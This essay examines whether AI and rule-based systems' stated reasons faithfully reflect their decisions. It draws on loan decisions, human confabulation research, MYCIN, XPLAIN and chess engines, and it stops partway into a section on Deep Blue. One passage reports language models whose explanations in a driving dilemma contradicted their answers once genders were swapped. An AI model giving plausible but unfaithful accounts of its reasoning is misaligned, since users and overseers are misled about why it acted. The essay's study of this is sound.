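# Whether a system's self-reported reasons can be trusted as evidence of its decision process

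## What would make a system's stated reason a true account of its decision?

A self-reported reason is a system's own statement of why it produced an output. It is a claim about the system's decision process, meaning the computation that produced the output, and it can be false. Its credibility depends a good deal on how the system produced the statement, which is rarely clear from the wording.

A bank's computer system refuses a loan to an applicant whose debt payments come to 46% of her income, and she receives one line of explanation: "Your debt payments are too high for your income." The bank could have produced this line in three ways. It may run a program that contains the rule "if debt payments exceed 40% of income, refuse" and prints the rule that led to the refusal. It may use a statistical model that returns only "approve" or "refuse", with a separate program that writes an explanation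 from the application and the verdict. Or a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may have processed the application, written "refused", and then written the explanation when she asked why. The applicant sees the same line in each case, but the first program reports the rule it used, while the separate program in the second case has no access to how the model reached its verdict. The language model's explanation is harder to classify, and this is the source of most of the difficulty in the subject.

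### Programs, networks and language models

A developer chooses every step and names every quantity in a hand-written program, so each has an intended meaning. The lending program divides debt payments by income to get the debt ratio, compares it with the lending limit of 0.40, and refuses the loan if the ratio is larger. The program can also keep an execution trace, a record of the steps it carried out on a given input, and someone with the trace and the code can follow the refusal from start to finish. The printout still needs checking, since a programmer can store the wrong sentence beside a rule.

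A neural network has no such lines to read, because it is in effect a very long formula. The application goes in as a list of numbers. The network multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this through many layers until it produces a single number, which the bank treats as the chance of default. An automatic training procedure sets the weights. It runs the network on past loans, compares the outputs with what the borrowers went on to do, and adjusts each weight to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. An engineer can record every multiplication that led to the refusal, but the record contains no intended meanings. No weight is labeled "debt ratio", and there may be no single place in the network that corresponds to it.

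A language model is a network that developers have trained on text. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A small routine picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. "Refused" comes out this way, and so does every word of the explanation. Those later words depend on the application, on the word "refused" that now stands in the text, and on intermediate numbers that the network computed from both, so there is a route by which the explanation could draw on whatever produced the refusal. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that it does. The training text also contained a great many human explanations of why banks turn people down, and the model could assemble a suitable sentence from those alone. (Many models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the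 final answer; whether that passage shows why the answer came out as it did is a separate matter.)

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are sceptical of self-explanations, the explanations that a model writes for its own outputs. They think genuine introspection is unlikely because the same process produces both the answer and the explanation, and that process has no further information about itself to draw on. This argument is based on how the models work, and experiments could still overturn it.

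### Faithful and plausible

Much of the vocabulary for sorting these cases comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece that separates two qualities earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper's example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness is the separate writing program, which learns from human-written explanations to produce text to accompany another model's decisions. If the bank swapped its lending model for one that refused the same applicant because of her postcode, the writing program would produce the same line about debt, because its inputs would not have changed.

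Jacovi and Goldberg are most concerned about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, which would do more harm than bad explanations that look bad. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning.

Asking people can measure whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model's process. Anyone who could judge faithfulness at a glance would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with explanations than without doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking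 explanations and their results improve, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

Whether a stated reason is faithful also doesn't depend on whether the decision was good. A model can get a case wrong and report accurately how it did so. "Refused because the surname begins with M" would be a terrible reason for refusing a loan, but if it were faithful, it would be very useful to the applicant because it would show what was wrong with the decision.

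A justification explains why a step is reasonable, but doesn't report that the system took it. "Borrowers whose debts exceed 40% of income default more often" may justify a lending rule, but it would be equally true if the bank's system had never used the debt figure. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as justifications for a person to weigh. That suits a doctor, who makes the final diagnosis and can test the argument against the patient. It is much less useful to a loan applicant, who wants to know what to change. If she pays down her debts because of a sound argument that played no part in the refusal, the bank may well refuse her again. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

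### What a true account may leave out

The printout of the debt rule omits nearly everything the computer did, including the division, the binary arithmetic and the movement of numbers in and out of memory, but nobody would call it false for that reason. Whether an account is faithful depends on the level of description, and at the level of lending rules, the program did compare the applicant's debts with a limit and refuse her because they exceeded it.

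Now suppose the limit is 50% in most of the city but 40% in her postcode. She would have got the loan at another address. "Your debt payments are too high" is still accurate, but it is a misleading answer to "why did you refuse me?" because it omits a factor that changed the outcome. An explanation is complete, at a stated level of detail, if it omits no such factor. A true account must be complete in this sense, but it can skip the arithmetic.

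Two measures that Jacovi and Goldberg describe from earlier work come close to testing this. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks as important. Sufficiency concerns what happens to the output when the tester keeps only those inputs. For the loan, removing the debt figure should weaken the case for refusal, and the debt and income figures alone should be enough to produce a refusal. If they are not enough, the explanation omitted something that contributed to the decision.

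The simplest way to find a factor that an explanation leaves out is to change that factor and keep everything else the same. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrate this with two patients whose records differ only in age. A language model asked to assess them for heart disease gives different answers, so a faithful explanation of either answer should mention age. The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model answered that the car should go straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model answered that the car should swerve, which contradicts that principle. One pair of answers is weak evidence, because language models can give different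 outputs to the same input on different runs, and the researchers collected only one answer per question. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced a similar mismatch on the same question, which makes a chance result less likely.

Changing one factor at a time can fail to identify the factor that produced a decision. Suppose the applicant also missed a payment last year, and the lending program has another rule that refuses anyone who has. The debt rule runs first and produces the refusal. Lowering her debts wouldn't change the result, because the missed-payment rule would then refuse her, and removing the missed payment would leave the debt rule in force. A tester can still see from the execution trace that the debt rule produced the refusal. Where there is no readable trace, as with a network, the tester has to vary factors together to catch cases like this, and the number of combinations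 grows fast.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any readable explanation of a neural model will be completely faithful. An explanation short enough to read only approximates the process, so for some inputs it will diverge from what the model does. Critics can therefore nearly always find a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider the series of papers that do so unproductive. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which kinds of input. A bank might show, for example, that its explanations are faithful for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed.

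A graded measure still needs something to compare the explanation with, but the field has no agreed definition of a model's "reasoning process". Existing tests rely on assumptions instead. One is that a model gives similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so inputs that any person would call the same may not be similar for the model. Testing is still possible, but a tester should measure how much the output changes under trivial edits before drawing conclusions from a meaningful one.

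### The human precedent

People's stated reasons raise the same problem. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments and argued that people who explain their own judgments often have little or no direct access to the process behind them. Their best-known evidence comes from a mock consumer survey in which interviewers showed 52 passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When they were asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it.

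Nisbett and Wilson held that people in this situation rely on a shared theory of what causes what. Sheerness sounds like a reason for liking stockings and their position on a table does not, so people cite sheerness and dismiss position. On this account, people are often right because the theory fits the case, and they are not lying when they are wrong. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on the drawbacks and benefits of this habit, calls an answer confabulation when someone gives it without knowing the truth and without meaning to deceive.

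If people draw their reasons from common theories, outsiders who hold the same theories should guess those reasons just as well. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this. Women read a long file on a job applicant in which the experimenters had varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the influences from one-line descriptions. On ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the measured effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. On ratings of liking, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the measured effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report does not prove awareness, and that to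 count as evidence of awareness it has to be more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. The same standard can apply to machines. A system that meets it has privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.

One objection to the stocking study is that the shoppers' stated reasons may have been true. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, take up this argument, which Smith and Miller first made in 1978. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and prefers the current pair unless it is worse than the one before. If the pairs are identical, this rule always selects the rightmost one. Position affected the order of the comparisons, but the shopper was comparing quality throughout, so both the report of "quality" and the denial about position were correct. *Telling Just What We Know*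 (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, makes the related complaint that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a mental process for the process itself.

The objection is partly right. "Quality" may well be a faithful account of the rule the shopper followed, but it omits position, the factor that led her to take this pair rather than one of three others exactly like it. The study cannot show that shoppers used such a rule because, as Newell and Shanks point out, nobody asked them about sequential comparison. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and acknowledged choosing situations for their studies in which they expected people to be wrong.

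Recent work gives a more favourable picture of human self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. Some participants chose 100 times between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, and between 35% and 47% of people correctly named the overall method they had used, against one in six by chance. Participants were also more accurate than observers who saw all the same choices and earned money for accuracy, which is the comparison Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. However, the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had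 told participants at the start to attend to how they were choosing, and every attribute that could matter was visible. By contrast, most people would not think to consider the position of a pair of stockings as an influence on their choice.

### What a stated reason is worth as evidence

Whether the speaker is a shopper or a lending model, the weight of a stated reason depends on a comparison that is easy to forget. It matters how often the system cites a factor when it used that factor. It matters just as much how often the system cites the factor when it did not. The likelihood ratio puts the two together:

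likelihood ratio = P(system says "I used X" | it used X) ÷ P(system says "I used X" | it did not use X)

The odds after hearing the reason equal the odds before hearing it (the prior odds) multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, however fluent the explanation is.

Two invented cases show how much the value of a stated reason as evidence can vary. In both, the applicant's adviser starts out thinking it 50% likely that debt figured in the refusal, then sees debt given as a reason. In the first case, a language model made the decision. Its stated reasons include debt in 90% of the refusals where it used debt and in 60% of those where it did not, because people usually give debt as the reason for refusing a loan. Out of 100 refusals, 50 of which involved debt, this produces 45 correct citations of debt and 30 incorrect ones. Since 45 of the 75 citations are correct,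 the adviser's belief rises from 50% to 60%. In the second case, a hand-written program prints the rule that fired. It prints the debt rule every time it used that rule and, because of a labelling fault, in 1% of the other refusals. Out of 100 refusals, this produces 50 correct citations and an average of half an incorrect one, so the adviser's belief rises to 99%.

| | Language model | Rule printout |
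|---|---|---|
| P(cites debt, given that it used debt) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| P(cites debt, given that it did not) | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 100 |
| Belief after the citation, from 50% | 60% | 99% |
| Belief after the citation, from 10% | 14% | 92% |
| Belief if it does not cite debt, from 50% | 20% | 0% |

The two systems cite debt at similar rates when it mattered, 90% against 100%. Nearly all of the gap between them comes from citing debt when it played no part. Plausible explanations tend to produce these false citations, because a reason that fits most loan refusals will appear in most explanations of them, whether or not it affected the decision.

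The starting belief should also include what an outsider could have guessed. In the job-applicant study, the readers' reports about intelligence were very accurate, but anyone who had already asked the outsiders would have learned almost nothing more from these reports.

To estimate the two probabilities, a tester needs cases where they know, independently of the explanation, whether the system used the factor. For the hand-written program, a developer can find this out by reading the code and the trace. For a network, the tester has to change the debt figure or some of the network's internal activity and see whether the refusal changes. The ratio holds only for that factor and that kind of case. A language model's explanations might be fairly informative about debt but useless about postcodes, because banks seldom cite an applicant's address as a reason for refusal and the training text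 will contain few letters that do. If the model almost never cites a postcode, whether or not the postcode mattered, the applicant can infer nothing from its absence in her letter.

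## How did rule-based programs explain themselves, and could the explanations be checked?

Anyone with the code and execution trace of a hand-written program can check the reason it prints against them. How well the reason matches depends on how the program generates it. Researchers studied this in detail in the 1970s and early 1980s, when they built medical advice programs, called expert systems, that stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules and procedures. The researchers expected doctors to ignore advice they could not question, so they gave the programs commands for questioning it.

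The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford to advise doctors on which bacteria were causing a severe infection and which antibiotics to give. It never went into routine use, but its developers wrote a full account of how it answered questions about its conclusions.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives Rule 009 as an example. If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and spherical, the rule assigns a certainty factor of 0.8 to the conclusion that it is *Neisseria*, a group of bacteria that includes a cause of meningitis. The certainty factor measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion if they definitely hold.

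A separate piece of code, the rule interpreter, decides which rules to try. It starts from the question it has to answer and works back to the facts it needs, a procedure called backward chaining. If the goal is to identify an organism, the interpreter proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It looks up the rules whose conclusions concern the organism's identity and takes the first one.
2. It checks the rule's conditions. If one of them concerns something it has not yet established, such as the family the organism belongs to, finding that out becomes a new goal and the interpreter starts again from step 1.
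3. If there are no rules for a goal, as with a stain result, it asks the doctor.
4. When it has what it needs, the rule either succeeds and adds its conclusion to the record, or fails. The interpreter then moves on to the next rule.

As it runs, the program builds an execution trace that its developers called the history tree. Each entry records a goal, the question asked or the rules tried, and whether each rule succeeded. When a rule creates a new goal, the program places that goal below the rule in the tree. The chain from the current question up to the top of the tree is therefore the stack of unfinished goals. The WHY command follows this chain upward, and the HOW command traces down from a conclusion to whatever established it.

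In one published consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed four commands instead of answering.

| Command | Where the program looked | What it printed, in short |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | One level up, at Rule 037 | The answer will help determine the organism's family. It is already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the family Enterobacteriaceae. |
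| WHY | Another level up, at Rule 003 | The family will help determine the organism's identity. |
| HOW, for the point about oxygen | Down, at the rule that set this value | Rule 027 gave 0.8 for "with or without oxygen" and 0.2 for "only without oxygen". |
| HOW, for the stain result | Down, at the doctor's own answers | "You said so", with the number of the question. |

The program generated these sentences from its rules. Its developers wrote every rule from a library of 60 basic components, each with an English template containing blanks. To print a rule, the program filled the blanks from the same stored rule that the interpreter used. If a developer changed the 0.8 in Rule 037 to 0.6, the next answer to WHY would show 0.6 without anyone editing any text.

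A reader with the rule, the history tree and the doctor's answers can check this kind of record, and the published example contains an error. Its history tree shows Rule 009 failing at the first condition, the stain. But the doctor had reported a gram-negative organism, which met that condition. The rule should have failed at the second condition, because the organism was a rod and not a sphere. The error is probably in the drawing and not in the program.

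Some of what MYCIN printed did not come from its rules in this way. As Scott and colleagues explain, the explanation facility could read the rules but not the code of the rule interpreter. Programmers instead wrote a set of routines, each of which answered one type of question and had built-in assumptions about the interpreter. The routine for "How do you know this value?", for example, assumed that a value came either from a rule or from the doctor. If a later programmer had let MYCIN take values directly from a laboratory database, this routine would have kept checking only those two sources until someone rewrote it.

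### Generated text and canned text

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) distinguishes two ways for a program to explain itself. The program can translate its code, or the trace of a run, into English, as MYCIN did with its rules. It can also display canned text, which a programmer wrote in advance and attached to parts of the program.

His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from MIT. Digitalis is a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not much larger than the useful one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. A high level of calcium in the blood is one sign of this sensitivity, so the advisor's code checked for it. If serum calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the code set a reduction factor of 0.75. Otherwise it set the factor to 1.00, which left the dose unchanged.

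Suppose a programmer decides that 0.75 is too cautious and changes it to 0.80 without editing anything else. The canned line in the table is invented, and the generated line follows the advisor's wording.

| | Original code | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a dose of 0.25 mg | Falls to 0.1875 mg | Falls to 0.20 mg |
| Text generated from the code | "I set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75" | "I set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.80" |
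| Canned text | "High calcium: dose cut by 25%" | "High calcium: dose cut by 25%" |

The canned line was accurate when the programmer wrote it. It became false because people can edit the code and the text separately, and nothing in the program connects the number in one with the number in the other. Values like these do change. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a rebuilt version of the advisor, with examples that use a calcium threshold of 11 and a factor of 0.8. If the old program had printed "Calcium is 10 or below, so no reduction" for patients who passed the check, and someone had carried that line over, a doctor would have seen it for a patient with a level of 10.5.

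Outdated canned text can still show part of what the program did. If the line belongs to the branch of code that handles high calcium, its appearance shows that this branch ran, and only the details are wrong. A tester can catch the error without seeing the code by entering two invented patients who differ only in calcium level, say 9 and 12, and comparing the doses. If the second dose is 80% of the first, the line about a 25% cut is false. But someone has to repeat such tests for every sentence after every change.

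Swartout had two further complaints about canned text. First, the programmer has to anticipate every question a user might ask, which is nearly impossible for a large program. Second, because the computer treats one stored sentence much like any other, it cannot give the same explanation in more or less detail, or point out that the calcium rule works like the potassium rule.

Swartout regarded consistency between the code and the generated explanation as assured. This claim is based on the program's design, not on measurement, and it requires the translating routine to work correctly. The explanation's words also come from the names programmers gave their variables and procedures, and Swartout warns that these names must mean something to the user. If a programmer stored the potassium reading in a variable called "serum calcium", the generated text would describe a calcium check that never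 took place. Unlike canned text, generated text changes with the code, but its accuracy still depends on programmers naming things correctly.

### What a faithful trace leaves out

Even with every label correct, a trace can be a poor answer to a doctor's question. Swartout prints the advisor's trace for a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid. After the user reported the disease, the program took four steps:

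- It added myxedema to a list of present and correctable conditions.
- It removed myxedema from a list of "degradable conditions".
- It set the reduction factor for myxedema to 0.67.
- It added myxedema to a list called "reasons of reduction".

Only the third step sets a number for the dose calculation. The other three are bookkeeping that lets the program report later why it lowered the dose. The trace presents all four in the same way, so a doctor could easily mistake the removal from the "degradable conditions" for a medical judgment. It also doesn't state plainly that the dose is going down. The trace accurately describes which program statements ran, but a doctor wants a medical explanation.

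The code compares a number with 10 and sets a factor, but it doesn't include the medical reasons for doing so. High calcium and digitalis each make parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to start setting the pace, and together they can cause ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The programmer used this knowledge to write the check, but the program can run the check without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

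Doctors ask for these reasons. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the advisor and say their questions aloud, and he answered them himself. One of them asked why the advisor recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The advisor's own routines could not have given this answer. The trials were informal and Swartout did not formally analyze them, so they don't show how often users want a justification and how often a report of the steps is enough.

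William Clancey ran into the same gap when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people mind for social reasons. The rule contains only the age and the prohibition. A doctor treating a child with a life-threatening infection might accept stained teeth in exchange for an effective drug, but the rule doesn't include the information needed to recognize that trade-off.

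Other MYCIN rules contain conditions whose purpose is not clear from the printed text. One rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author included the age condition to screen out children, on the assumption that they are not alcoholics, but in a WHY answer it would look like part of the medical evidence, as if adults were more prone to the infection. An intervention would not reveal the condition's purpose. If a tester changed a patient's age from 40 to 17, the rule would stop applying and its conclusion would disappear. The test would correctly show that the program used the patient's age, but neither the test nor the trace could show whether age has anything to do with the disease.

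According to Clancey, the certainty factors in MYCIN's cause-and-effect rules generally mixed probability with costs and benefits, so a number could also reflect how important it was to consider a disease when choosing treatment. MYCIN printed 0.8 as "strongly suggestive evidence", so a doctor could read such a number purely as strength of evidence and misunderstand it, even though the program had printed exactly the number it used.

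Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical rationale. It tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It could therefore ask about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) simply because of the rule numbers. A physician might have had a good reason to ask in that order, but if MYCIN had given that reason, its explanation would have been false, though more convincing than the true one.

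Swartout assumed that the programmer had at least known the missing reasons. Clancey's experience with doctors makes this doubtful. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Nisbett and Wilson had argued something similar about people's explanations of their own judgments. Some rules may have begun as an argument that the expert later stopped needing, and others may have come from experience without any argument. Clancey later recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". It took him more than a decade to decide that a better label would have described them as his team's representations of what three doctors knew.

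### Recording why the code was written

Swartout's solution, a system called XPLAIN, used a second program to write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. This program drew on two collections of medical knowledge that people had entered by hand. The first, the domain model, held facts about causes, for example that high calcium and low potassium can each make the heart more likely to lose its normal rhythm. The second held general principles about what to do, for example that a patient should get less of the drug if something about the patient adds to one of its dangers.

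The writing program started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals, including anticipating toxicity. The principle about reducing the dose fitted this goal, so the program searched the domain model for findings that cause the same dangerous change as too much digitalis. High calcium and low potassium both matched. The program created a more specific goal for each, such as "if calcium is high, reduce the dose", and kept breaking goals down until it reached built-in operations like multiplication. The resulting tree had the working code at the bottom and, above each piece of code, the goals, principles and facts that had led to it.

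When a user asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN consulted this tree. It stated the larger goal (anticipating toxicity), then the causal facts that had matched the principle, and finally the action (reducing the dose if calcium was high). It could add "as with decreased serum potassium" because the calcium and potassium checks came from the same principle. Developers could mark bookkeeping steps as relevant only to programmers, and XPLAIN left those steps out of explanations for doctors.

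The causal facts in such an explanation play no part in the calculation for a particular patient. In one of Swartout's examples, the program compares a calcium level of 13 with the threshold of 11 and reduces the dose, just as it would if a person had typed the same code. The justification describes how the code came to exist, and a developer can test that. If someone deleted the link between calcium and heart rhythm from the domain model and reran the program that writes the advisor, calcium would no longer match the principle and the new advisor should contain no calcium check. A comment that a programmer added to the finished code would have no such connection to it. If the medical facts in the model were wrong, XPLAIN's explanation would repeat those errors, though it would still accurately describe how the code came to exist.

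Working through the reasons exposed an error that the traces could not have shown. If a patient had two sources of sensitivity, XPLAIN allowed the program to apply two reductions one after the other only if their effects were additive, and myxedema did not meet this condition. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so that the drug builds up in the body, rather than making patients more sensitive to it. The disease therefore belongs in the calculation of how fast the drug leaves the body. The old advisor had reported its factor of 0.67 accurately but had wrongly treated myxedema as a source of sensitivity.

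This approach took a lot of extra work. Developers had to write down the causes and general principles in a form that the writing program could use, instead of simply typing the rule they wanted. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the advisor, but the new version still lacked, among other things, the routines for judging whether the patient was improving and the model of how the body excretes the drug. He also set aside several hard problems in automatic programming, such as how to recover when a line of development leads nowhere. Even in the finished parts, some reasons were not recorded. XPLAIN could not explain the conditions it used when combining steps, including the one that myxedema failed. Developers also supplied the numerical weights, so a doctor who wanted to know why a weight was 4 and not 3 would still have had to find the person who chose it.

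Swartout thought the extra work was less of an objection than it seemed. He had first planned to write the design records by hand, but came to believe that once a computer had enough knowledge to explain a program properly, getting it to write the program was not much harder. He also considered software that would infer the reasons behind finished code, but it would need about the same body of medical knowledge, and would sometimes have to guess because different reasons can lead to the same code. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report on a successor to XPLAIN, Paris is more cautious, calling it "a daunting task" to capture the complete reasoning behind a system's design. The project recorded only the parts most useful for explanations.

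### Should an explanation follow the program's reasoning?

By the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether an explanation had to be faithful. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) put fidelity first in a list of nine requirements. They argue that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning to be trusted, so a program should build its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve the problem. They reject canned text for the reason Swartout gave, that it can stop matching the code.

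Moore and Paris also wanted explanations to suit the user, and thought a program could do both. Their example is a program that suggests improvements to code in the programming language Lisp, such as replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Its knowledge base contains many differences between the two commands, but this user wants code that is easier to maintain, so the program mentions only that SETF has more general uses. It then defines a term that its record of the user lists as unfamiliar. The program chooses what to mention and define based on the user, but every statement comes from the knowledge base.

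The explanation could still mislead, because the planning routine that composed it had persuading the user as one of its explicit goals. A routine that chooses among true statements for their persuasive effect could omit one that mattered to the decision. Here the choice seems sound. The adviser's knowledge base defines a change that improves maintainability as one that brings in a more general command, so the reason given to the user is the one that qualified the change for recommendation.

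In 1992, Wick and Thompson argued instead for what they called reconstructive explanation, which deliberately departs from the program's line of reasoning to suit the user. The steps a program takes to reach an answer may be a poor way for a person to understand it, so on their view the explainer should be free to construct a better line of reasoning afterward, producing a post-hoc explanation.

Clancey's work on MYCIN, written nine years earlier, supports this position. He built a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to the course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. Its explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus* was that an alcoholic is more likely to inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and has weaker defences against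 infection. MYCIN had only matched the word "alcoholic" and applied a weight, without using either of these facts.

Clancey considered rewriting MYCIN to reason through these causes itself, which would have made the explanation faithful, but decided that this was not always appropriate. Doctors usually cannot confirm each step of an infection in a particular patient. They use weak associations to go from symptoms to likely diagnoses, then use the causal explanation to check that everything fits. If he is right, the best way to reach a diagnosis differs from the best way to explain it, and requiring the explanation to match the reasoning strictly would make either the diagnosis or the explanation worse.

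Swartout saw a use for "white lies", his term for the simplified accounts that teachers often give first and correct later. An earlier version of the Digitalis Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version based the size of the cut on how low the potassium was. He suggested presenting the threshold version first, because it is easier to grasp, and then explaining the difference. That second step is essential, because a doctor who had heard only the simple version would expect the full cut for a patient whose potassium was just below normal, but the later version would make a much smaller one.

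Much of the dispute depends on what the user wants the explanation for. A doctor can check a reconstructed argument against the patient's case, but cannot rely on it as a record of how the program reached the diagnosis. Clancey's explanations of the meningitis rules show how relying on it this way can mislead. His program removed screening conditions before it wrote an explanation, since they contribute nothing to the medical argument. If a rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, the program would drop the age condition. The remaining explanation, about inhaled bacteria, applies equally well to a 17-year-old who drinks heavily, so a doctor who read it would expect the rule to apply to him too. MYCIN would not apply it, and the history tree would show that the rule had failed because of his age.

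## What can developers verify about a chess engine's move, before and after learned evaluation?

A chess engine normally gives a move and a number but no explanation, so anyone who wants a reason has to work it out from how the engine made its choice. For decades, developers could do this much as they could with MYCIN's rules, because people had written all the code. Many developers have since switched to neural networks for evaluating positions. Stockfish, an open-source engine, made this switch but kept the same basic design for the rest of the program, so comparing its versions before and after the change shows fairly directly which checks a developer loses.

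### How search and evaluation pick a move

A classical engine searches through possible moves and replies, and uses an evaluation function to score the position where it stops following each line. Scores are traditionally in pawns, so +1.00 means White is better by about the value of one pawn, and −1.00 means Black is. The search then works backward, taking the continuation with the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's, until every move available in the current position has a score.

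Suppose an engine's evaluation function adds three terms. Material compares the two sides' pieces and pawns, mobility compares how many moves they have, and king safety compares how exposed their kings are. White can capture a pawn or play a quiet move. If White captures, Black can attack White's king, or win the pawn back but expose its own king. After the quiet move, Black has only one reply.

| Line | Material | Mobility | King safety | Total |
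|---|---|---|---|---|
| White captures, Black attacks | +1.00 | +0.20 | −0.50 | +0.70 |
| White captures, Black wins the pawn back | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| White plays the quiet move, Black replies | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.40 |

Black does better by attacking, since +0.70 is lower than +0.90, so the capture is worth +0.70. The quiet move is worth only +0.40, so the engine captures. Along with the move, it reports a score of +0.70, a depth of two half-moves (one by each side), and the principal variation, which is the line of best play it found for both sides. Here that line is the capture followed by Black's attack. These outputs come directly from the search, so in a working engine they accurately reflect what the search found.

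The table doesn't yet show why the engine chose the capture. A developer might conclude from the top row that the engine captured because the move wins a pawn, despite the danger to White's king. They can test this by deleting one term from the evaluation function and running the search again.

| Term deleted | Capture | Quiet move | Engine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.70 | +0.40 | Capture |
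| Material | −0.30 | +0.40 | Quiet move |
| Mobility | +0.50 | +0.10 | Capture |
| King safety | +0.10 | +0.30 | Quiet move |

King safety counted against the capture in the reported line, so rescoring that line without the term raises the score to +1.20. But when the engine searches again without the term, the capture falls to +0.10. Black no longer has a reason to avoid winning the pawn back, because the evaluation no longer penalizes an exposed king. The engine's original choice therefore depended on king safety in a line that its output never showed. The explanation "it wins a pawn" is true but incomplete, because it omits the king safety term.

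A developer can learn more by changing a term's weight gradually than by deleting the term. In this example, the engine keeps choosing the capture as long as the king-safety weight is between about 29% and 150% of its original value, so the choice depends on the term being there but not on its exact weight.

Real engines also skip a lot of work. Once the search has scored the capture at +0.70, it can drop the quiet move as soon as it finds one reply that holds White to +0.40, even if Black has thirty other replies. Black could choose that reply, so the quiet move can't be worth more than +0.40. This shortcut, alpha-beta search, doesn't change the result, but it often leaves the engine with only an upper limit on the scores of the moves it rejected. A user who wants to know how bad a rejected move was may have to make the engine search it separately.

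### Deep Blue and the unexplained rook move

The same tests are much harder to run on a large hand-written engine. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, had more than 8,000 features in its evaluation function, ranging from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns. During the match it searched an average of 126 million positions a second, or nearly 23 billion in three minutes, the time allowed for a typical move. A person reading one position per second would need about 700 years to go through them.

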